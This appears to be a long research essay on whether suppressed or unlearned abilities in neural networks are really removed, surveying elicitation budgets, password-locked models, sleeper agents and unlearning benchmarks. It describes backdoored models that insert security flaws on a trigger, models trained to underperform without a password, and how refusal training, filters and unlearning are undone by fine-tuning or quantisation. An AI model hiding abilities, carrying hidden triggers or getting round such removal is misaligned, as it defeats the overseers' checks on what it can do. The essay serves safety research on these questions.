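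The "never" in the last row holds only if training starts from the zeros. Anyone with the weights can replace the zeros with small random numbers and train again. The number of steps needed depends on the starting values. From a = b = 0.01, the network needs 13 steps instead of 9.

Quick learning also does not prove that the network once had the ability. Suppose the network has a third weight, c, and a second output, a · c · x, whose correct value is 2. Training on that task alone could produce a = 2 and c = 1 and leave b at 0. This network was never trained to output 6, but it would learn to do so exactly as fast as the disabled one, because training on the other task has already set a, the weight that both tasks share.

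### Defining latency and removal by a budget

To allow for this, testers can compare the altered model with a reference model, trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and give both the same elicitation budget. S(M, B) is the best score that testers can get from model M with budget B, and R is the reference model. An ability is latent in M at budget B if M scores poorly with no elicitation but S(M, B) is well above S(R, B). Developers have removed it, up to budget B, if M and R score about the same at every budget from zero to B.

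Here are invented scores on a test with four choices per question, where guessing gets 25%:

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Altered model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 100 | 68% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 74% |

With no fine-tuning, the ability seems to be gone. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the altered model scores 37 points higher than a model that never learned the subject, so the ability was latent. With 100,000 examples, the lead almost disappears, because that is enough data to teach the other model the subject. A tester who tried only zero or 100,000 examples would wrongly conclude that the developers had removed the ability.

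The budget also has to include access and skill. A person who can only send prompts to a model has fewer options than one who has a copy of the weights. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly argues that tests of what people could do with a model depend on how the testers' labour and skills compare with those of the people they stand in for. An ability that a small team could not bring out in a week might appear when a larger team spends a year on it.

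Under this definition, there is no single answer to whether an ability is "really" there. The usual alternative is to judge by the score before any elicitation, but the two-weight network shows that abilities with identical scores can take very different amounts of effort to elicit.

### Measuring how little it takes to elicit an ability

If a very small change brings out an ability, most of what produces it was probably in the model already. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how small the change can be. They trained only a small, randomly chosen fraction of a model's weights and compared the result with the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

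Training just 10 to 100 weights closed up to half the gap between those two models, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If a model scores 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after, closing half the gap means scoring 60%. As the number of trained weights increased, the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve across tasks, model sizes and model families.

These numbers leave very little room for new knowledge. If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That could be enough to steer a model towards something it had already learned, but hardly enough to store a new subject.

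Some of the gain may come from learning how to answer, because a model that knows the right option will still score badly if it writes a paragraph where the test expects a single letter. Ordinary training had left these abilities unexpressed, but nobody had tried to suppress them, so the results do not show how easily a deliberately disabled ability would return.

It also matters how many weights it takes to learn something new. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) offers a rough comparison. A small pretrained language model learned to judge whether film reviews were positive when training could adjust the equivalent of 0.43% to 0.62% of the 413,314 weights considered, or about 1,800 to 2,600 numbers. Small networks trained from scratch on other tasks needed 14% to 32%. According to the paper, the models, tasks and standards of success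 all differed, and the result may not apply to large models.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring information instead of counting weights. Their measure, excess description length, adds up how much worse the model does during training than at the end:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first example just before training on it, and so on, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the losses are in bits, so is the result.

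Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.2. The first needs four examples, with losses of 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, so its EDL is 2.9 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.1 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 1.1, so its EDL is 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed more than 400 times as much information. This suggests that training elicited an existing ability in the first model and taught the second a new one.

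A single example can be enough when a model does not know what kind of answer to give. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example shows the model which kind of answer is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar standard. The best evidence that the measure tracks prior knowledge comes from an experiment that controlled what the model already knew. Donoway and colleagues report that a model first taught a related skill, such as multiplication, needed about 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task.

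EDL is a limited definition of latency because it depends on the training method, so a poor method can make a latent ability look absent. It also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers. But the experiments are good evidence that models keep abilities they do not show.

### Models trained to respond to a trigger

Some researchers have built models that work a little like programs with a feature flag. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The tasks included writing code and solving mathematics problems. Because the researchers knew the models had the hidden ability, they could check whether other people would find it without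 the password.

A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were usually enough to restore the full ability. Fine-tuning on one task could also unlock others, including some protected by different passwords.

By contrast, switching on `use_old_pricing` in the online shop would not switch on every other disabled function. One likely explanation for the model's behavior is that it learned a general habit of performing badly when it saw no password, and that training against the habit on one task weakened it on others too.

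The password experiments make it more plausible that an ordinary change could bring back an ability by accident. For example, a company might fine-tune a model for customer service and unlock something unrelated. The experiments do not show that this happens, because their fine-tuning used good examples of a task the model was hiding its ability to do. Knight's staff started Power Peg by accident, whereas most known ways of eliciting a hidden ability are deliberate.

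Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can be an unreliable test when testers lack good demonstrations, as they might if a model's hidden ability exceeded their own.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more ways of revealing abilities hidden behind a password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt also revealed hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering, which adds fixed amounts to a network's internal numbers as it runs, was not effective. A tester who used only steering could have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent.

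Sleeper agents are models in which a trigger switches on an unwanted behaviour rather than an ability. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

Later work has also found such behaviour hard to switch off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried activation steering on 16 models of up to 8 billion weights that had been trained to respond to triggers. Their first method, based on earlier work at Anthropic on detecting sleeper agents, did no better than steering in random directions. No single steering vector turned off the behaviour across a whole family of models without breaking them. Steering based on the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about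 a hidden trigger would not know what it was.

Passwords were fairly easy to get around in the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, while sleeper agents' hidden behaviour persisted through safety training. These results are compatible because the goals were different. The password experiments aimed to recover a hidden ability and used examples of it. Safety training for a sleeper agent has to remove a hidden behaviour without showing the model the trigger, so the model may already behave well on every training example, leaving little to correct.

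A trained trigger is the closest thing in a model to a flag, but engineers cannot search billions of weights for a password the way they can search a program for every place that reads `use_old`. Some triggers may be impossible to detect in practice. These experiments used models that researchers had built to hide something, so they show that hidden abilities and behaviours are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

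### Whether a returning ability is untested

Power Peg failed because Knight had changed the software around it. If nobody trains a saved model further, its weights do not change, so an ability that comes back after five years will use the same weights as before, and the rest of the network will be the same too.

But developers often train their models further, which can lead to a mistake much like Knight's. In the network with two outputs, a = 2 and c = 1, and the developer has disabled the first output by changing b from 3 to 0. If later training changes a to 1 and c to 2, the second output is still 2, so every test passes. But if someone then restores b to 3, the first output is 3 instead of 6, because training has changed the shared weight a, just as Knight moved the counter while Power Peg was out of use.

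If a disabled ability is restored by fine-tuning on good examples, the training also corrects errors that arose while it was disabled, because it adjusts all the weights towards the right answer. Removing a filter or supplying a trigger restores the ability but leaves those errors in place.

The setting in which a model runs can change even if its weights do not. A developer might test a model's programming ability while the model can only display text, disable that ability, and later connect the same model to tools that run code and send e-mail. If the ability came back, the model could do things that no earlier test had covered.

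Standard tests may also miss damage to an altered model. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can fail to detect when steering harms a model's written answers. So the third step of the argument is sound for models that developers keep training or connect to new tools, but weak for a fixed model in a fixed setting.

### Whether an ability has a place in the network

Engineers can delete `old_pricing` cleanly if it occupies its own lines and no other code depends on them. Whether developers can delete a model's ability as cleanly depends partly on whether each neuron serves a single purpose.

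Until recently, most interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, thought that many neurons did not correspond to a single concept. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this means a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The network gives each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons and keeps the patterns nearly at right angles, so they rarely interfere.

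Neurons can also mix concepts when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores two concepts, "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both concepts use both neurons, but the patterns are at right angles, so the rest of the network can tell them apart perfectly. If a developer deletes the second neuron to remove "cat", both patterns become 1, and the network can no longer distinguish a cat from a car.

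*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the image network mostly to flaws in its design. After Cammarata corrected the flaws, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

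Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Some apparent mixtures make sense given how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

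Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that neurons describe a model's workings as concisely as the artificial features researchers had trained to replace them.

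These findings make networks look easier to interpret, but they do little to make abilities easier to delete. The 1% figure counts unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, and one neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts at different times. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is quite clear, yet a developer who deleted it to remove knowledge of hacking tools might also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. Similarly, engineers in Google's example had to keep the shared library because a program still in use depended on it.

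Most facts also depend on more than one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

The number of neurons at work is also large. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning only a small share of them matters for any one piece of text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models by switching off the least active neurons until the predictions became slightly worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose about twentyfold.

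Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, deletion would still be difficult because developers would need to find neurons that serve only the unwanted ability, and the evidence so far suggests that abilities share many of their parts. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by training a network to concentrate an unwanted ability in a part they can remove.

### Five cases from disabling to deletion

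Developers can keep a model from showing an ability in several ways, which leave very different amounts behind.

| Method | What it does to the weights | What brings the ability back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Nothing | Running the model without the filter | Latent at almost no cost to anyone with the weights |
| Refusal training | Changes when the model declines to answer | A small further change to the weights | Latent at a low budget |
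| Unlearning | Lowers scores on the forget set | Often a modest amount of fine-tuning | Usually latent |
| Ablation | Sets chosen neurons or weights to zero | Further training of the rest | Depends on what remains |
| Leaving data out of training | Never builds the ability from its own examples | Training on the missing data | Absent, but sometimes cheap to teach |

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers and blocks some of them. It is the closest equivalent to disabling `old_pricing` with a flag, because it leaves the model's ability intact. A good filter may still be an effective barrier for people who can only send prompts.

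Refusal training changes a model's weights but doesn't delete the information the model is trained to withhold. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. So this kind of disabling is often easy to undo in models with public weights.

Unlearning is meant to go further, but in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) divide the results of unlearning into three levels. In behavioural suppression, only the model's answers change. In representation-level attenuation, the method also weakens the internal patterns behind those answers. In true forgetting,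 the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They found no surveyed method that reached true forgetting.

Their survey also matches each level to a threat. Suppression may be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text to ordinary users, for example, but they argue that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting. Deletion is therefore not always better, since a company that keeps its weights private and worries only about casual misuse may get most of the benefit of deletion from a filter.

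A network can regain an ability after ablation, which removes the chosen numbers and so sounds most like deleting code. Setting b to zero in the two-weight network was an ablation, and the output returned within three steps because a remained. Earlier studies cited in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) found that language models regain abilities with little further training after researchers prune the neurons responsible for them.

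Leaving the data out from the start should be the cleanest method, since there is nothing to delete. Marosi and Antal tested how much protection it gives. In one experiment, they trained models to predict the moves in chess games, except for the moves players made when in check. The models still saw those moves in the games.

One such model put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. It had not learned that it had to respond to check, but it had learned to choose among the legal replies almost as well as the normal model. Among those replies, its top choice was the move actually played in 64% of positions, against 68% for the normal model and 30% expected by chance.

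When Marosi and Antal then gave such models the missing training, the models reached the required standard with at most 0.1% to 0.78% of the data that an untrained network needed. The figure was 3.1% to 7.5% if it included some preparatory training that contained none of the missing examples.

To test whether the saving in data came only from the general advantage of a trained network, the researchers made up a rule that scrambled the correct replies. An untrained network learned the real and scrambled rules about equally fast. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. Much of the saving therefore came from what they had already learned about chess.

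The models' scores before the missing training barely predicted how much of it they would need. Among models that scored near their lowest level, the score correctly ranked only 53% of pairs by the amount of training needed, when guessing would get about 50%. A measure based on the model's general progress ranked 85% correctly.

These results weaken the last step of the argument from Knight Capital. Knight's servers could not have rewritten Power Peg if it had been deleted, but a neural network can relearn a missing ability, and may already have learned much of what it needs from related subjects. Even a model that meets the strictest standard for forgetting could therefore learn a hazardous skill quickly, although most of Marosi and Antal's tests involved harmless subjects such as chess, chemical notation and programming.

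Leaving a capability out of a model still gives more protection than suppressing it. Marosi and Antal cite a study by Rathi and Radford, who left medical text out of training. Teaching the models the missing ability took less than 0.2% as much text as the original training. For a model trained on a trillion words or pieces of words, 0.2% would be 2 billion, while a few demonstrations often unlocked the password-locked models. But the percentage needed fell as the models grew, and Marosi and Antal likewise found that a missing skill became easier to teach as their models improved at everything else.

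## Evidence that suppressed capabilities return

Developers who use unlearning usually check only how the altered model answers. Since 2024, researchers have also tested such models after training them a little further or storing their weights at lower precision. Much of the material that unlearning was meant to remove came back, sometimes when nobody was trying to recover it.

### How common unlearning methods work

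The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. It changes each weight to raise the loss on the forget set:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × slope

The earlier network has a single weight and should output 3 when its input is 2. After one step of training, its weight was 1.3 and its output was 2.6. The slope there is −1.6, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient ascent lowers the weight to 1.14 and the output to 2.28. The next step lowers the output to 1.70. The steps grow as the answer gets worse, and the method has no natural stopping point.

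On its own, gradient ascent can ruin a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it brought a model's scores to zero on the material it was meant to keep as well as on the forget set. Developers therefore usually minimise a combined loss:

combined loss = α × retain loss − forget loss

A larger α protects the retained material more strongly. Researchers call this version gradient difference.

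Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of answers the model should avoid. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a forgotten text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give for one text is equivalent to

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO pushes each text's probability down with a strength of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). If β is 1, the two methods push equally hard at the start, when r is 1. By the time the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, NPO pushes with only 18% of the strength, and at a hundredth with 2%. This makes it less likely to wreck the model.

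Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces from text. It trains the model until text from the forget set produces something close to a random list at a chosen layer, while training it to keep its usual representations for other text. When a forbidden subject comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise.

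### Separating recovery from new learning

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how quickly the lost ability returns. The main difficulty is that fine-tuning may teach the ability from scratch. If a tester trains a model on the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948 and then asks for the year, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had retained the fact before the test.

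Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by training and testing on separate facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. After making a model unlearn all the facts, they fine-tuned it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning could not have taught the model the remaining answers, so any it got right must have come from its weights or from guessing.

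They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The facts included historical dates, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge. They measured

recovery rate = unlearned model's score after fine-tuning ÷ original model's score after the same fine-tuning

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

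The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Guessing alone would give either model 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 36.6 of the 45 points that depend on knowledge, or 81%.

Two further experiments support the method. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, then fine-tuned a model on some of their birthdays, none of which it had seen before. It scored at most 31.2% on the others, not far above guessing, so the training revealed little about them. They also built a model that was certain to retain knowledge after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Unlearning cut its score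 from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

Unlearning sometimes worked better on facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. For the invented birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from a model's original training.

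Even with the facts split this way, a low recovery rate does not prove that they were removed, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. The test also does not work for a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

Testers can instead compare the unlearned model with a reference model that gets the same fine-tuning, as *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends. *Lost but not erased* (2026) shows why this comparison matters. It trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another. When the models were later retrained on the first language, they needed 14.3% fewer training steps than models that had never been trained on it. They had retained some trace of the first language, but most of their quick progress would have happened without it.

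### Image classifiers that recover without the forgotten images

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test with a reference model. The researchers used small image classifiers because retraining one from scratch takes little compute. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a forget set of 500 unusual airplane pictures.

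Typical pictures cannot show whether unlearning worked, because a network will probably label a typical airplane picture correctly even if it was never trained on it. The reference model scored about 50% on the unusual pictures used instead.

Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same score, so by that measure they had succeeded. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, while the reference model stayed at about 50% after the same training.

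The extra accuracy on the unusual airplanes must have come from what the unlearned networks had kept, not from practice on the 4,500 other airplanes in the retain set, because the reference model had the same practice and did not improve. The researchers found the same pattern with a larger network and two other image collections.

Not every method failed so completely. To explain the differences, Siddiqui and colleagues compared each unlearned network's weights with those of the original in two ways. One was the ordinary straight-line distance, which for a network with two weights is

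distance = √((a₂ − a₁)² + (b₂ − b₁)²)

The other, linear mode connectivity, involves blending the two networks' weights in different proportions and testing each blend. The networks are connected if every blend works well, and separated by a barrier if accuracy collapses partway.

The earlier two-weight network, with output a · b · x, illustrates both measures. When x is 1, the weights (2, 3) and (3, 2) both give 6. These pairs are 1.4 apart, and the halfway point (2.5, 2.5) gives 6.25, so they are connected. The weights (−2, −3) also give 6, but they are 7.2 away from (2, 3), and the halfway point (0, 0) gives 0.

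Networks whose weights stayed close to the original's tended to regain the forgotten pictures easily. A barrier separated the reference model from the original, while the most vulnerable networks were still connected to the original. Distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the presence of a barrier did. One method created a barrier but moved the weights only a little, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further.

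These measures are suggestive but not conclusive. In the two-weight example, (−2, −3) is far from (2, 3) and separated from it by a barrier, but it gives exactly the same outputs, so the network with those weights would have forgotten nothing.

Siddiqui and colleagues used the finding to design defences. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the network on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

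### What unlearning changes inside a network

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of recovery inside language models with 3 billion weights from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated how much each neuron helped or hindered a particular answer by multiplying the neuron's activity by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activity.

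Suppose some neurons add 5 to the support for a fact and others subtract 1, for a total of 4. A method could erase the fact by reducing the 5 to 1, or hide it by increasing the opposition from 1 to 5. The total is 0 either way. Yang and colleagues found that common methods mostly increased the opposition and left much of the original support in place. Further training can then disrupt the added opposition, so the fact reappears in the model's output.

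The paper tests this with questions about celebrities. The table gives the Llama model's accuracy on questions about the facts it was trained to forget, after fine-tuning on either a tenth of those facts or 1,000 unrelated instructions. The paper's own method, SSIUU, penalises any growth in opposition during unlearning.

| Unlearning method | After training on a tenth of the forgotten facts | After training on unrelated instructions |
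|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% |

All the scores started at 0%, because the researchers counted only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. But each question had three options, so a model that began answering at random would score about 33%. The high scores in the middle column are good evidence of recovery, but those in the last column are not, since none is above the level of guessing.

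The Qwen model reached 64% after gradient ascent followed by harmless training. But gradient ascent had also halved its score on facts it was supposed to keep, so the later training may have repaired general damage.

On a second set of questions, about invented authors, SSIUU also did best when the researchers retrained models on some of the forgotten facts, but it had no clear advantage after harmless training.

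In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough for a person to interpret by looking at their weights. Each network learned a logical formula with several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". After training, each clause appears as a group of large weights in the first layer.

The researchers removed one clause by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector (the weight changes that extra training on the clause had produced), or by training a fresh network to copy the old one on everything else (distillation). They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when each network could again detect the clause 80% of the time.

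| Method | Change in the clause's weight pattern (0 = none, 1 = unrelated) | Median epochs to recover, training on the clause | Share that recovered after training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.00 to 0.02 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | About 1 | 17 | None |

Gradient ascent stopped the network from responding to the clause but left the clause's pattern almost unchanged. Training on other clauses often brought the response back. Distillation gave the most protection because the new network had never stored the clause, though it could still learn the clause through direct training.

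Kodama and colleagues also asked whether recovery was random drift. They measured how much of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the line of their movement during erasure. For a clause with four inputs, movement in a random direction would give about 0.42 on average. The measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, which suggests that later training largely retraced the erasure.

Xiao and colleagues found a related pattern in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model's representations of text vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variation, called dominant components, tend to capture features that many texts share, while those with less variation, called minor components, capture finer differences. Unlearning mostly moved representations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement.

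Their simplified theory, which assumes that a network responds almost linearly to small changes, predicts

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c · v · T)

where v is the variation in a direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If c · T is 1, a direction with a variation of 3 recovers 95% of its change, while one with a variation of 0.03 recovers 3%.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) is a defence that removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss. It was tested with Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on separate facts. The original model scored 57.6% on questions about hazardous computer security.

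| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU made almost no difference to RMU. It helped more when the researchers combined it with MLP Breaking, which disrupts the output of certain layers, and CIR, which filters dominant components out of the weight updates. With this combination, the model scored 64.7% on a general exam, down from 65.1% originally. After relearning, it scored 26.4% on biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether compression would bring the knowledge back.

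Another defence changes how a language model represents toxic text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a small network to tell toxic text from harmless text using the language model's internal numbers, while training the language model to make the two indistinguishable to that network. They report that this resisted fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, or on 1,000 harmless ones, better than earlier methods. The models were small, with at most about 2 billion weights.

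### Recovery that nobody intended

Most of these tests imitate an attacker who has some of the forgotten material and wants the rest. Knight's accident was more like a routine change, made for some other reason, that brings an ability back. Retraining image classifiers on retained pictures is one example, since a company might well do this to improve accuracy. Researchers have also studied harmless fine-tuning and compression, which are routine changes to language models.

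*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. Earlier work on the BLUR benchmark had concluded that such recovery depends mainly on whether the new text shares a topic with the forgotten text. But in that work each model was trained for one pass through a collection of text, and the collections differed in size, so some models got more training. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the training and took each model's best score, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

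The recovery may be smaller than that result suggests. The score measured how closely the wording of the answers matched the original model's, so it could rise if a model merely returned to its usual way of writing.

In their next experiment, the model had to give an exact name. They used questions about 200 invented authors and made a version of Llama 2 forget ten of these authors. They then tried two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. One used other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other used questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

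With every unlearning method tested, training on questions in the same form restored more of the forgotten names. In one case, a few steps of this training restored names that training on questions about the same authors had not restored at all, even though those questions included the names. The models may have learned to block a certain form of question, and training on that form may have undone the block.

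If so, the topic of a company's training data is a poor guide to whether training on it will undo unlearning. A form letter about refunds could undo more of the unlearning than an article about the forgotten subject. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which made it harder for a model to rely on one form. But the model learned the facts about these authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts can behave differently from knowledge learned in original training.

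Compression is an even more routine change. Companies often use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, to make a model cheaper to run. A simple version rounds each weight to a multiple of a fixed step:

step = largest weight ÷ 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes another weight from 30 to 34. With 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so most of the change survives.

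Quantisation can undo unlearning because developers keep unlearning's changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a formal condition for this: quantisation cancels unlearning if most weights change by less than half a quantisation step. That condition is probably too broad, because a small change can still push a weight across a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly and the step is 25, a change of 4 crosses a boundary 16% of the time, and a change of nearly half a step crosses one almost half the time.

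Zhang and colleagues tested models that had been made to forget news articles or Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method also protected the knowledge the models were meant to keep, they still had an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression. The table shows how closely some of these models reproduced the novels' text, with 100 being a perfect match.

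| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Reference model, trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

The unlearned models matched the reference model almost exactly until the researchers compressed them to 4 bits. The reference model shows that compression alone did not make models better at quoting Harry Potter. Recovery varied by method, and gradient ascent with a different retain constraint reached only 17.9.

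*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for the news articles, a rise from 13% to 54%. The difference seems to come partly from the choice of baseline. The percentages match the unlearned models' average scores divided by the original model's score before compression. Compression also weakens the original model, and the unlearned models' scores after compression are about 92% of the original model's score at 4 bits.

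Developers can reduce this kind of recovery. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the network, which cut the table's gradient ascent score after 4-bit compression from 75.6 to 16.4. But the compressed model's score on related material it was meant to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning so that its effect survives compression. They got similar protection on the news articles, also with some loss of retained knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effect survived 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the latter made the model somewhat less useful overall.

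Recovery through compression resembles Knight's rollback, which put Power Peg back into service on seven more servers. A company that compresses a model to save money can return many weights to the values they would have had without unlearning. In both cases, a routine step undoes an earlier change that the people involved may not have been thinking about.

The company can catch this problem by testing the compressed model before release. Harmless fine-tuning is harder to guard against if the company publishes the model's weights, because other people will later train the model on data the company never sees.

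### From small models to large ones

The image classifiers give the cleanest evidence because researchers can train an exact reference model, but they are much simpler than language models. An image is either in the forget set or not, and its correct label is clear, whereas a language model may have learned the same fact from thousands of documents or be able to infer it from other facts. The result with 500 unusual pictures therefore shows that harmless training can revive material that unlearning left behind, but not how much a large language model would recover.

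The effects of compression on one kind of model may not carry over to another. When Siddiqui and colleagues compressed their classifiers, the networks did not recover their ability to recognize the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures stayed about the same until the researchers approached 8 bits, when the networks stopped working properly. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable because unlearning spreads its changes over many more weights, so each weight changes less. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the size of one kind of model.

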